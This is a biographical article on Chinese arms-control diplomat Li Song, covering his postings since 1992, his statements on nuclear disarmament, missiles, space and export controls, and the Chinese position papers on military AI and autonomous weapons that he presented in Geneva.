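# Li Song: career of a Chinese arms control diplomat

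## The posts Li Song has held since 1992

Li Song is a Chinese diplomat who has spent most of his career on arms control. Since 2023 he has headed China's mission to the international organizations in Vienna, the best known of which is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. He was still presenting China's position on Iran in Vienna on 9 September 2026, according to *中国代表：政治外交解决才是伊朗核问题出路* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. From 2019 to 2023 he was China's Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva, where he presented China's first position paper on military uses of artificial intelligence.

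Li studied at what is now China Foreign Affairs University, a Beijing school that trains diplomats, graduated in 1992 and joined the Foreign Ministry soon afterwards. The graduation year comes from China Daily's *Biography of Li Song* (2012), a short sketch that gives no dates for his early jobs. The only real source for those dates is a biographical note that the UN Information Service (2023) issued on 28 February 2023, when he took up the Vienna post. The table follows that note except in the Geneva row, where the title and starting year come from Chinese appointment notices.

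| Years | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | Attaché | Department of International Organizations and Conferences, Foreign Ministry, Beijing |
| 1995–1997 | Attaché, then third secretary | Mission to the UN Office at Geneva |
| 1997–2003 | Third secretary, deputy director, then director | Department of Arms Control, Foreign Ministry, Beijing |
| 2003–2006 | Counsellor | Mission to the UN, New York |
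| 2006–2012 | Counsellor and deputy director-general | Department of Arms Control, Foreign Ministry, Beijing |
| 2012–2014 | Minister counsellor | Mission to the European Union, Brussels |
| 2015–2018 | Minister and deputy chief of mission | Embassy in South Africa, Pretoria |
| 2019–2023 (UN Information Service: 2018–2023) | Deputy Permanent Representative and Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs | Mission to the UN Office and other international organizations, Geneva |
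| Since 2023 | Permanent Representative | Mission to the UN and other international organizations, Vienna |

The diplomatic ranks rise from attaché through third secretary and counsellor to minister, the grade just below ambassador. The UN Information Service gives only the years, so the gap between the Brussels and Pretoria posts could be a few days or well over a year.

### The Department of Arms Control

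Li spent about twelve years, in two stretches, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which handles disarmament, non-proliferation (keeping weapons of mass destruction from spreading) and export control. According to the ministry's page on the department, its main tasks are to develop policy, organize treaty negotiations and guide China's missions abroad on these subjects. The last task matters most for understanding Li's later career, because officials in his old department guide the work he has since done as an ambassador.

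The department was new when he joined it. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, date its creation to autumn 1997 and describe four divisions: one for nuclear issues, one for chemical and biological weapons, one for conventional weapons and missiles, and a "comprehensive" division that mainly did research for the others. Li rose to director during his first stretch there. A director in a Chinese ministry usually runs a division, but neither biography identifies which one.

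Hsu (1999) writes in *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control* that before 1997 the ministry's international organizations department supplied most of China's representatives to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum in Geneva for negotiating disarmament treaties. Li started in that department and then went to Geneva, so his first two jobs fit this older route into the field. He moved to the new department in 1997, as did Sha Zukang, who had been China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament and became the department's first head. There is no direct evidence that Sha brought Li along as a junior colleague, though it is plausible.

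Li's early career coincided with some large changes in Chinese policy. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, in the year he entered the ministry. In 1996, while he was in Geneva, it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, which had been under negotiation since January 1994. His role in these events is unknown. The China Daily sketch says he took part in many important arms control meetings but doesn't name any of them.

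The ministry did not make policy alone. According to Gill and Medeiros, the army and the research bodies around it strongly influenced policy in the late 1990s, and the decision to sign the test ban set off a hard internal fight in which the nuclear weapons laboratories were among the doubters. Hsu describes the new department's job as building consensus and turning it into an official position. A Chinese diplomat's statement on arms control is therefore often the result of negotiation inside Beijing, and its text seldom shows whose views prevailed.

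### New York, 2003–2006

UN records from 2004 show Li in China's seat at two Security Council meetings on resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution requires every state to refuse support to terrorists and other non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to pass and enforce laws against such activity.

Six days before the vote, the Council held an open debate on the draft. The UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) lists Li as China's representative in the afternoon session. Egypt and Mexico objected there that the Council was starting to legislate for all states, and Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked it not to rush. The listing shows that Li attended but is not evidence that he helped negotiate the text.

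His statement of 9 December 2004 is more useful, because the record of the UN Security Council's *5097th meeting* (2004) includes it in full. At that meeting the Romanian ambassador Mihnea Motoc, who chaired the committee that oversees the resolution, presented the committee's first report. Only 86 states and one organization had by then submitted the required accounts of what they were doing to comply.

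Li called the committee's progress encouraging. He hoped that states would pursue non-proliferation peacefully, cooperate on the basis of equality and trust, and strictly follow international law. He wanted the committee to treat national reports fairly and hire more experts from developing countries. He also pointed out that China had been among the first to submit a report.

Li's speech was cautious compared with the others that morning. Like China, the Philippines and Pakistan wanted more experts from Asia and Africa. Pakistan, Brazil and Germany all linked the resolution to disarmament, and Brazil specifically to disarmament by states that already possess weapons of mass destruction. Li, who was speaking for one of those states, did not mention disarmament. The omission may mean little, since his statement was only five short paragraphs. He spoke in Chinese and the English text is an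 interpreter's, so little can be concluded from its exact wording. The record does show that by 2004, while still a counsellor, he was senior enough to speak for China in the Council on weapons of mass destruction.

### Deputy director-general, 2006–2012

Li returned to Beijing in 2006 and rose to deputy director-general, the rank directly below the head of a department. The tier is small. An earlier version of a Chinese Foreign Ministry page lists two deputies under the current director-general, Sun Xiaobo, and the latest version lists one. The UN Information Service lists "counsellor" and "deputy director-general" together for the whole period, so the date of Li's promotion is uncertain, but he was deputy director-general by December 2009.

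That month the ministry posted a speech he had given at NATO's annual conference on arms control. North Korea had carried out its second nuclear test earlier in the year, and the Six-Party Talks among the two Koreas, China, the United States, Japan and Russia had stalled. Li (2009), in *Statement by Mr. LI Song*, ruled out force under any circumstances and called for an early return to the talks. He explicitly opposed a North Korean bomb, denied that China had ever helped the programme, and criticized unnamed people in other countries for using North Korea as a pretext to seek nuclear weapons themselves.

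In the speech, Li described peace and stability on the Korean peninsula as "equally important" to removing nuclear weapons from it. That position gives a reason to resist heavy pressure on Pyongyang, which someone who put denuclearization first could justify even at some risk of upheaval. Li was hopeful about the diplomacy, citing North Korea's assurance to Premier Wen Jiabao that October that its goal of denuclearization had not changed, but he warned that a couple of contacts would not settle the matter.

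Li answered readers' questions about Iran in an online interview on 18 January 2012, part of a series with twelve Chinese diplomats. According to China Daily's *China urges talks in Iran nuclear issue* (2012), he opposed the use of force and defended the six-country talks, in which the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany had dealt with Iran since 2006. He responded to the accusation that China was helping Iran build nuclear weapons by saying that it never had and never would, and that no third party should interfere with normal trade and energy cooperation between the two countries.

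The denial covers only weapons. China did have civilian nuclear dealings with Iran in the 1990s, which it defended as legal under the NPT. Gill and Medeiros recount that in 1997, under American pressure, it agreed to halt two projects: the sale of two power reactors, and a plant to make uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment facilities process. The plant would have filled a gap in Iran's suspected route to enriched uranium. These dealings do not contradict what Li said in 2012, but they explain why the question kept coming up and why he paired the denial with a defence of ordinary trade.

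Li's public statements probably contained very little of his own thinking. At NATO he called for a new security concept featuring "mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and cooperation", and in the interview two years later he used the same four terms in the same order about a different problem. These are official formulas, and they are good evidence of Chinese policy and of the subjects the ministry trusted him to handle in front of foreigners. His private advice to his superiors, which would be better evidence of his influence, is not public.

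### Brussels and Pretoria, 2012–2018

The next six years are the least documented. Li went to Brussels as minister counsellor at China's mission to the European Union, then to Pretoria as deputy chief of mission, the embassy's second-in-command. The UN Information Service is the only dated source for either title, and its note doesn't describe his duties. China Daily's sketch predates both postings.

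Neither job title includes arms control. He may have continued to work on it in Brussels, where a large mission divides its work by topic, but this is a guess. His rank in Pretoria implies that he helped run the embassy as a whole. Judging by the titles, the two jobs were a long break from arms control, of the kind that gives a technical expert the broader experience expected of an ambassador.

### Geneva and Vienna: titles and dates

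The Geneva post centres on the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, so any member can block a negotiation. The Vienna post has a wider scope. Vindobona's *Meet the Permanent Representative of China to the International Organizations in Vienna* (2023) lists the IAEA, the organization for the nuclear test ban treaty, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime among the bodies where Li represents China. In both cities, the ambassador presents the government's positions, which are decided in Beijing.

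Sources differ on Li's title in Geneva and the year he started there. The UN Information Service lists him as "Permanent Representative to the United Nations in Geneva" from 2018 to 2023, which would make him head of the mission. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's appointment notice names him deputy permanent representative and Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs, replacing Fu Cong. Xinhua's *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors* (2019) gives the same two titles and dates the announcement to 3 February 2019.

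The Chinese notice is the better source for Li's title because it comes from the government that appointed him, and Beijing used the same double title when it named his successor. The UN Information Service itself gave the correct title for an earlier holder of the post, Wang Qun, in *New Permanent Representative of China presents credentials*. In Arms Control Today's *The ‘Pursuit of a Win-Win Situation’ at the Conference on Disarmament*, the editors introduced Wang as disarmament ambassador and also as "permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament". Careless shortening of that second title may have produced the mistake in Li's biography.

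The year is harder to establish. Beijing announced the appointment in February 2019, but its announcements can come after the event, as Li's next move showed, so he may have left Pretoria and even begun work in Geneva late in 2018. Or the biography may simply leave out a gap between the two jobs.

Li presented his credentials, the formal letter that accredits a diplomat, to Ghada Waly, the head of the UN Office at Vienna, on 28 February 2023. Seventeen days later, on 17 March, China's legislature announced that President Xi Jinping had appointed him to replace Wang Qun, according to Xinhua's *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors* (2023). The February date is the better one for when he took up the post, because he presented his credentials in Vienna that day, whereas March is only when Beijing made the change public.

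The date his successor was appointed also does not show when Li left Geneva. Beijing named Shen Jian as the new disarmament ambassador on 8 October 2023, in another of that year's Xinhua notices headed *Chinese president appoints new ambassadors*, but Li had presented his credentials in Vienna more than seven months earlier. Shen may have started work before the announcement, as Li did in Vienna, or the post may have been empty for part of the year.

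## Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva, 2019–2023

Li left a much fuller public record in Geneva than in any earlier post, because the job consisted largely of speaking at meetings that the UN summarizes and the Chinese government publicizes. Each October his work moved from the Conference on Disarmament to New York for the annual session of the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. He also spoke at treaty conferences. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists three speeches he gave at the 2022 NPT review conference and one at a 2019 meeting on the treaty that bans biological weapons.

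Fu Cong, Li's predecessor and by then head of the Department of Arms Control, spoke for China in the First Committee's general debate in October 2019 (Fu, 2019, *Statement by Ambassador FU Cong*). Li spoke later in the session, on nuclear weapons. By October 2022, Li headed the delegation and gave the general-debate speech himself. In that speech, *Statement at the General Debate by H.E. Amb. LI Song*, Li (2022) called the "Cold War mentality" the biggest threat to world peace. He used the phrase about the United States in nearly every speech of these years.

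### Nuclear weapons and missiles

Li's argument about nuclear weapons changed little between 2019 and 2022. He said that China had promised never to use them first and never to use or threaten to use them against states that have none, and that it kept only the minimum its security required. He argued that the United States had made the world more dangerous, and that it and Russia must disarm first because they had by far the most weapons. American diplomats answered that China was expanding its arsenal while refusing to talk about it.

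His most detailed explanation came on 14 May 2019, when the Conference held an informal session on nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In *Remarks by H. E. Ambassador Li Song on Nuclear Strategy*, Li (2019) first objected to the topic, which was not on the formal agenda and which he thought belonged under nuclear disarmament or the prevention of nuclear war. He called deterrence policies that allow first use one of the greatest threats to peace. He said China's own nuclear weapons exist to protect it from nuclear attack. Since that is also deterrence, he was criticizing the readiness to use nuclear weapons before an enemy does.

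As a remedy, he proposed a promise of no first use by all five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had sent the other four a draft treaty to this effect in January 1994. Nobody can verify such a promise, because the missiles a country keeps for retaliation could also be used to strike first. The promise would also weaken the American commitment to defend allies with nuclear weapons if necessary.

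An earlier speaker had complained that China avoided dialogue on strategic stability, and had suggested bringing it into the disarmament process between the United States and Russia. Li denied the charge and pointed to a recent meeting of the five states in Beijing. He flatly rejected joining the US-Russian process because China's arsenal was much smaller. He said drastic American and Russian cuts would create the conditions for others to join. But he named no level at which China would do so, and a condition this vague could delay its participation indefinitely.

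On 2 August 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 agreement with the Soviet Union that eliminated both sides' ground-launched shorter- and intermediate-range missiles. Four days later Li told the Conference that Washington wanted to free itself from the treaty to seek a military advantage, according to *Chinese envoy deeply regrets, firmly opposes U.S. withdrawal from INF Treaty*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. He dismissed the renewed American call for three-way talks as a diversion.

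The US delegation focused mainly on Russia that day. UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Hears Statements* (2019) reports that the delegation blamed the treaty's end on Russia for developing and fielding a cruise missile that violated it. After China's statement, the delegation added that President Trump had called for talks that included Beijing because of China's military posture, the events in the South China Sea and the modernization of Chinese nuclear weapons. China asked what the South China Sea had to do with nuclear disarmament, and said that a country with over 100,000 troops abroad had no grounds to accuse others of militarization.

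The strongest part of the American complaint was that China had never joined the INF Treaty. InDepthNews reported a US claim from the same month that China had 2,000 missiles that the treaty would have banned if China had been a member. Li's defence that China's nuclear arsenal was extremely limited doesn't really answer this, because the treaty also covered conventionally armed missiles. China also had an obvious interest in preserving an agreement that restricted the United States and Russia but not its own missile force.

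The two governments clashed again in the First Committee on 22 October 2019. The US ambassador Robert Wood said that China looked set to double its nuclear stockpile over the next decade and refused meaningful talks. Li replied that "the culprit is the United States" for the lack of progress on disarmament, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Debates Global Divisions between Nuclear ‘Haves and Have-Nots’*. In the exchange that followed, China again turned down three-way negotiations and called the United States a bully in the South China Sea. The US representative said his country would no longer let China claim to be peace-loving. Earlier that day, Finland's delegate had complained about "blame games, endless rights of reply and other distractions".

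Li's best argument in October 2019 was that the American global missile defence system could neutralize other countries' deterrents, a warning reported in *Chinese Ambassador Extraordinary and Plenipotentiary for Disarmament Affairs Li Song Elaborates* (2019), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A small arsenal deters only if some of its missiles would survive a first strike and reach their targets, so defences that could stop the few survivors are a serious problem for a country like China. But the same reasoning gives China a motive to build more missiles, which fits badly with Li's assurance that China takes no part in arms races.

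By August 2022 his demands had become more specific. In *Statement by H.E. Amb. LI Song on Nuclear Disarmament*, delivered at the NPT Review Conference in New York, Li (2022) called on the United States to give up its global missile defence system, keep intermediate-range missiles out of Europe and the Asia-Pacific, and bring home the nuclear weapons it stations abroad. He also wanted it to end its nuclear umbrella over allies, and warned against copying NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements in Asia. In a passage on Taiwan, he promised that China would thwart separatism and outside interference; his remarks of May 2019 contain nothing comparable.

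Li did report some cooperation among the five nuclear-weapon states. In January 2022 their leaders had jointly declared that they wanted to prevent nuclear war and avoid arms races, and China had led their work on a new glossary of nuclear terms. Li also asked the five to state openly that they did not intend to keep nuclear weapons forever. He returned to this in October, arguing in *Amb. Li Song's speech at UNGA Thematic Discussion on Nuclear Weapons* (Li, 2022) that the NPT's indefinite extension gave nobody a right to possess nuclear weapons indefinitely.

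Li's last major confrontation in Geneva came on 28 October 2022, a day after the United States published its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. The review projected that China would have at least 1,000 deliverable warheads by the end of the decade. According to Global Times' *US Nuclear Posture Review brazenly ‘tailors’ nuclear deterrence strategy against China* (2022), Li dismissed the US remarks about China's forces as groundless speculation about normal modernization. He accused the United States of lowering the threshold for nuclear use and said that China would not give in to nuclear blackmail. Xinhua's *Chinese disarmament ambassador blasts US Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) reports that he also accused the United States of exaggerating competition between major powers in the document.

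Li was right about the relative size of the arsenals. Finland's delegate noted in 2019 that the United States and Russia had over 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. The American side was closer to the truth about growth. The US Defense Department put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and above 400 in 2022, so by its count the doubling that Wood had expected over a decade took only a few years. Kawala Xie of the *South China Morning Post* noted that Li repeated the no-first-use pledge in October 2022 just as signs of a build-up emerged from the Communist Party's congress in Beijing. The pledge and the build-up are compatible, since a country can expand its forces and still intend to use them only in retaliation. The build-up is much harder to reconcile with Li's claim of great restraint, unless the "minimum" that security requires had roughly doubled.

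The dispute over transparency was partly about what the word means. Zhang (2022), in *Diplomat*, quotes Li calling China's nuclear strategy and policy the "most responsible and transparent" of any nuclear-weapon state. China states clearly when it would use nuclear weapons but does not publish how many it has, which will matter more to a rival planning its own forces.

### The arms trade and space

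Li took a much milder tone on conventional weapons. On 26 August 2019 he addressed the yearly conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional arms and which China then attended only as an observer. In his general statement, he praised the treaty and said that China was "seriously studying" whether to join. China joined in July 2020, though diplomats often use such phrases to put a question off. Li's part in that decision is unknown.

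He also told the conference that most of China's export controls went beyond the treaty's requirements. One of them does, since China sells arms only to sovereign states and the treaty doesn't forbid sales to other buyers. The three principles he listed for Chinese exports are weaker. They require that a sale help the buyer defend itself, not harm peace and stability, and not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. None of them mentions the risk that the buyer will use the weapons for atrocities or serious human rights abuses, which the treaty obliges exporters to assess.

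In a 2021 speech to a UN conference in Geneva, Li again confronted Washington, this time over weapons in space. He urged the United States to stop being a "stumbling block" and join talks on a treaty. Zhou, in *China urges US to join talks on preventing arms race*, quotes him as saying that the United States "wants to dominate outer space". China and Russia had proposed a treaty in 2008 to ban the placement of weapons in space and the use of force against objects there. Washington suspected that the proposal was an attempt to hold back US space technology. It also objected that the draft did not make clear what counts as a weapon in space or how to verify compliance.

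The definition matters because almost any manoeuvrable satellite could ram another, and because a state can attack satellites from the ground. China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007. A ban on placing weapons in orbit would not stop states from building such missiles.

Britain and other Western states preferred to start with rules of responsible behaviour. The United Nations' *First Committee List of draft proposals for the 76th session* (2021) shows that the British resolution on such rules passed by 163 votes to 8, with 9 abstentions, on 1 November 2021. China voted against it. So did Cuba, which objected, among other things, that the text treated threats from the ground as the main ones and ignored the Chinese-Russian proposal, according to a United Nations summary of the debate. A Russian resolution against being the first to place weapons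 in space also passed that day, by 124 votes to 35, with 22 abstentions. Most governments evidently saw no need to choose between the two approaches, though the British text had wider support.

### President of the Conference on Disarmament, 2022

Li presided over the Conference on Disarmament in early 2022, according to UN records. Its members each hold the presidency for about four weeks in turn, and China's term began when the session opened on 25 January, as CGTN's *China vows to play constructive role as rotating president* (2022) reported. Early in Li's term, the Conference approved requests from non-member states to take part in its work, according to UN Geneva (2022). Li declined to hold a full meeting on gender, a topic many delegations had raised, because the Conference had discussed it thoroughly the year before.

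His main task was to get agreement on what the Conference would do that year. It had been unable to negotiate a treaty for more than two decades. Li proposed a deliberately short text that set up five subsidiary bodies to discuss all the agenda items, without instructing any of them to negotiate. The text did not mention the proposed fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Japan and several Western members wanted most to negotiate this treaty, while Pakistan had long opposed one that would cover only future production. Leaving the treaty out made agreement possible but removed much of the text's substance.

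The attempt to adopt the text at the last meeting of Li's presidency failed, partly because members could not agree on the meeting's format. Covid-19 had kept the entire French delegation out of the room, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Continues Discussions on a Draft Decision on the Work* (2022). France would accept a decision in a hybrid meeting but not in an in-person one that it could not attend, while Russia insisted on an in-person decision. Members had not agreed on the text either. France, with British support, wanted the new bodies to build on the Conference's past documents, the United States preferred Li's simpler original wording, and India asked for more time. Li conceded that no decision was possible that day and left the matter to his Colombian successor.

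The Conference adopted his revised text on 22 February, at the first meeting under Colombia's presidency. In UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Adopts Decision on its Work for 2022* (2022), many delegations thank Li. Thanks to an outgoing president are routine, but Japan, Germany and India praised the way he had handled the text despite their reservations about it. New Zealand's delegate was blunter about the result, regretting that the bodies had no clear mandate and only four short sessions, and saying that the Conference could not exactly be proud of the decision. Mexico's delegate recalled recently declaring the Conference brain-dead. China called the outcome "a victory for true multilateralism".

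Li deserves credit for the agreement, because the Conference adopted the text he had negotiated just days after he left the chair. But the agreement was only to hold discussions, and it did not lead to treaty negotiations. The Conference set up the same five bodies again in 2025, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs concedes in its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Disarmament Machinery* (2025) that they failed to agree on substantive reports.

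### The resolution on peaceful uses

China also began a campaign at the General Assembly against restrictions on technology exports, which Li led in its second year. In 2021 China proposed a resolution entitled "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security". *Arms-curbs proposal by China passed in UN* (Zhang, 2021) describes it as China's first arms control proposal at the UN in 30 years and names Geng Shuang, China's deputy permanent representative in New York, as the diplomat who argued for it. There is no firm evidence of what Li did for the resolution that year.

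The resolution concerns goods and knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the full text. The resolution urges states not to keep export restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations, and asks the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views, including on which restrictions on developing countries are "undue". China had its own grievance about export controls. A government white paper, republished by China Daily, says that China applied in 2004 to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinates limits on missile exports, and China was still not a member.

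The First Committee approved the text on 3 November 2021 by 75 votes to 55, with 43 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 78 to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021). In both votes, more states opposed it or abstained than voted in favour.

Li introduced the follow-up resolution on 2 November 2022. He complained that developing countries still faced unreasonable restrictions on materials, equipment and technology, and assured delegates that a vote in favour was not "an act of taking sides", according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly First Committee adopts Chinese-tabled draft resolution* (2022). The committee approved it the next day, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 7 December as *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses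 in the context of international security* (2022).

Critics of the resolution worried that it would undermine the groups through which supplier states control sensitive exports. The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered in 2024 that, under the groups' own guidelines, they should not obstruct legitimate civilian trade. The guidelines do contain this principle, but they leave each supplier to judge which trade is legitimate. China wanted that judgement debated at the UN, where importing countries have a say.

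## The papers on artificial intelligence of 2021 and 2022

As disarmament ambassador, Li presented two Chinese papers on artificial intelligence to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts particular conventional weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols that bind only the states that join them. Since 2014 its members have debated lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. Both of Li's documents were position papers, in which a government states its policy to a conference without binding itself or anyone else.

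Li presented the papers, but no known source shows that he wrote them. Officials in his old department in Beijing, which guides such work, probably drafted or at least approved both texts.

### Military uses of AI, December 2021

Li submitted the first paper on 13 December 2021, the opening day of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. According to Xinhua, he described it as China's first proposal for regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the convention. The second claim is true only on a generous reading, because CCW members had been discussing autonomous weapons for seven years and had agreed on eleven guiding principles for them in 2019. The paper may have been the first there to address military AI as a whole, of which autonomous weapons are one part.

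The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is short and has eight headings. Under the first, strategic security, China calls on countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. China worries that one side's lead in AI could upset the strategic balance and make miscalculation more likely. It also opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security.

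Li stressed this part in his speech. SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quotes him opposing the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and asking great powers in particular for restraint. He named no country, and as worded the request applies to China too, but Chinese officials regularly make this complaint about the United States. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Department of Arms Control, told the First Committee that Washington was "obsessed with absolute strategic advantages", according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). Sun was talking about nuclear forces and missile defence, which were also Li's main grievances in Geneva.

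The paper is firmest on human control. It says that weapon systems that use AI "must be under human control", and that countries must try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Humans must bear final responsibility, and operators need training. But China does not define human control. It could mean that a person approves each attack, or only that a person watches the system and can interrupt it. These are very different requirements for an army that wants its weapons to react faster than people can.

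China mostly repeats existing obligations under humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war. New weapons must comply with the law, and countries should reduce civilian casualties and prevent indiscriminate effects. The ethical standards are looser because the paper refers to "national or regional" norms, which lets each country apply its own.

To manage risk, China proposes "tiered and categorized regulation", with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. It also wants countries to limit the spread of military AI and to avoid fielding technologies too early if they could have serious consequences. The paper doesn't specify which uses belong in which tier.

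The last heading, international cooperation, is more about trade. China asks developed countries to help developing ones govern AI, and opposes "overstretching the notion of national security" and man-made barriers in science and technology. The same argument appears in the peaceful-uses resolution, which the General Assembly adopted eleven days later. A supplier state could object that some of these barriers exist to prevent the spread of military AI, which the paper itself lists as a risk.

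Beijing presented the initiative as a contribution to global rules. Zhao (2021), in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech*, quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin as saying that the initiative promoted the principle of "AI for good". The Chinese paper calls for a universal international regime but contains no draft treaty, deadline or method for checking compliance.

### The weapons China would ban

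The 2021 paper does not single out any weapon for prohibition. China did that in a paper for the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, the *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, dated 9 August 2022. Li was still ambassador, but his name does not appear on the paper.

China cites the 2021 paper there and invites further discussion based on it. It repeats several of the earlier proposals almost word for word, including self-restraint in research, tiered regulation and human involvement throughout a weapon's life. It omits the warning about absolute military advantage and instead asks for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate defense development".

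China considers the definition of autonomous weapons the key to negotiating any practical controls. It wants the talks to cover only weapons that carry a lethal payload and use their autonomy to kill, which would exclude even a fully autonomous reconnaissance drone. China argues that much of the technology also has civilian uses, so broader talks would produce more disagreement and probably no result.

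China then proposes to divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would ban, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these basic characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries a sufficient payload and means to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or exercises control at any time while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
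- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- Evolution: it learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations.

China suggests a legal ban on weapons with all five characteristics, modelled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which is often cited as a ban adopted before the weapon was used. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also be usable within the basic rules of humanitarian law, which require distinguishing civilians from combatants, keeping civilian harm proportionate to the military gain, and taking precautions. Each country would choose its own measures for regulating such weapons.

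The two categories leave a large gap. An attack drone could kill everyone it encounters, with nobody supervising it or able to call it back, but never learn anything new. It would have four of the five characteristics, so the proposed ban wouldn't cover it, but it clearly wouldn't be acceptable either, since no human controls it. The working paper does not explain what should happen to such a weapon. China also calls the list of characteristics open-ended. If a weapon must have all of them to qualify, every addition would narrow the ban.

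### The ethics paper, November 2022

Li submitted the second position paper on 16 November 2022, at a meeting of the CCW's members in Geneva. According to Xinhua (2022), he told them that AI offered enormous benefits but had also brought uncertainty that could lead to "fundamental ethical concerns". He wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and to serve sustainable development.

The 2022 paper is much broader than the 2021 paper, which was about how states arm themselves. Most of it concerns civilian life, and it deals mainly with how states should regulate companies and researchers. China asks governments to protect privacy, make it easier for people to withdraw consent to the use of their data, monitor the quality of AI products, and prepare emergency and compensation measures. It also asks them to plan for worst-case scenarios and build early-warning systems.

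China Justice Observer, a Chinese legal website, confused the two papers in a 2022 summary. The summary's headline, "China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications", fits the 2021 paper, but the points it lists are about discrimination, human rights, data quality and unlawful uses of AI. It mentions defence once, in a list of areas that the misuse of AI could affect.

Most of this is out of place under a treaty on conventional weapons. The CCW has no authority over privacy or product quality, and its members could do little with the paper except take note of it. China probably submitted it there partly because the meeting gave it an audience for its broader views on AI governance. The paper ends with a call for an international agreement on AI ethics that would respect different countries' ways of governing AI. In it, China also objects to "exclusive groups" and to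 malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development. Li had made a similar complaint in New York two weeks earlier, when he introduced the second peaceful-uses resolution.

### Criticism and China's answers

The narrow definition of a banned weapon has drawn the most serious criticism. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that requiring a weapon to have all five characteristics excludes a wide range of weapons, many of which China is developing. These weapons could still break humanitarian law, for example by failing to distinguish civilians from combatants in cluttered surroundings. He adds that the more autonomy a weapon has, the harder it is to decide which commander is responsible for an unlawful attack.

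The text of the working paper shows that Mako is right about the definition. China would also give up very little under the ban, because humanitarian law already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between targets, and few commanders would want a weapon that they could neither stop nor predict. Mako's claim about China's own programmes is harder to assess because he names no Chinese system. China is legally obliged to review new weapons, but he says it reveals very little about how it does so. He finds other major powers similarly secretive.

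China has defended its definition by arguing that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully. In the working paper, it points out that an attack has several stages, from observing to acting, and that autonomy in some of them need not make the attack indiscriminate. This is a reasonable argument against banning all autonomy in weapons, but it does not explain why a weapon should need five faults before states ban it, when the lack of any human control and of any way to stop it would seem to be enough.

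China can answer the complaint that its papers bind no one by saying that it supports a binding agreement in principle. In October 2025 the Chinese Foreign Ministry backed negotiations on such an agreement "when the conditions are mature". Mako takes this to mean after states have agreed on definitions and scope. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member, including China, could delay the negotiations indefinitely.

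China has said less about its own weapons. In March 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But he was responding to a question about the US Department of War, which had reportedly demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He repeated the principle of 2021 and did not say what the Chinese army is building.

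### The CCW talks of 2025 and 2026

China has kept to these positions since Li left Geneva. Its *Working paper* (2025), submitted for the CCW meeting that November, cites both position papers as China's proposals for regulating military AI, but gives them only one sentence, less than it devotes to clearing landmines. China again calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons, as its Foreign Ministry had done in October 2024. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

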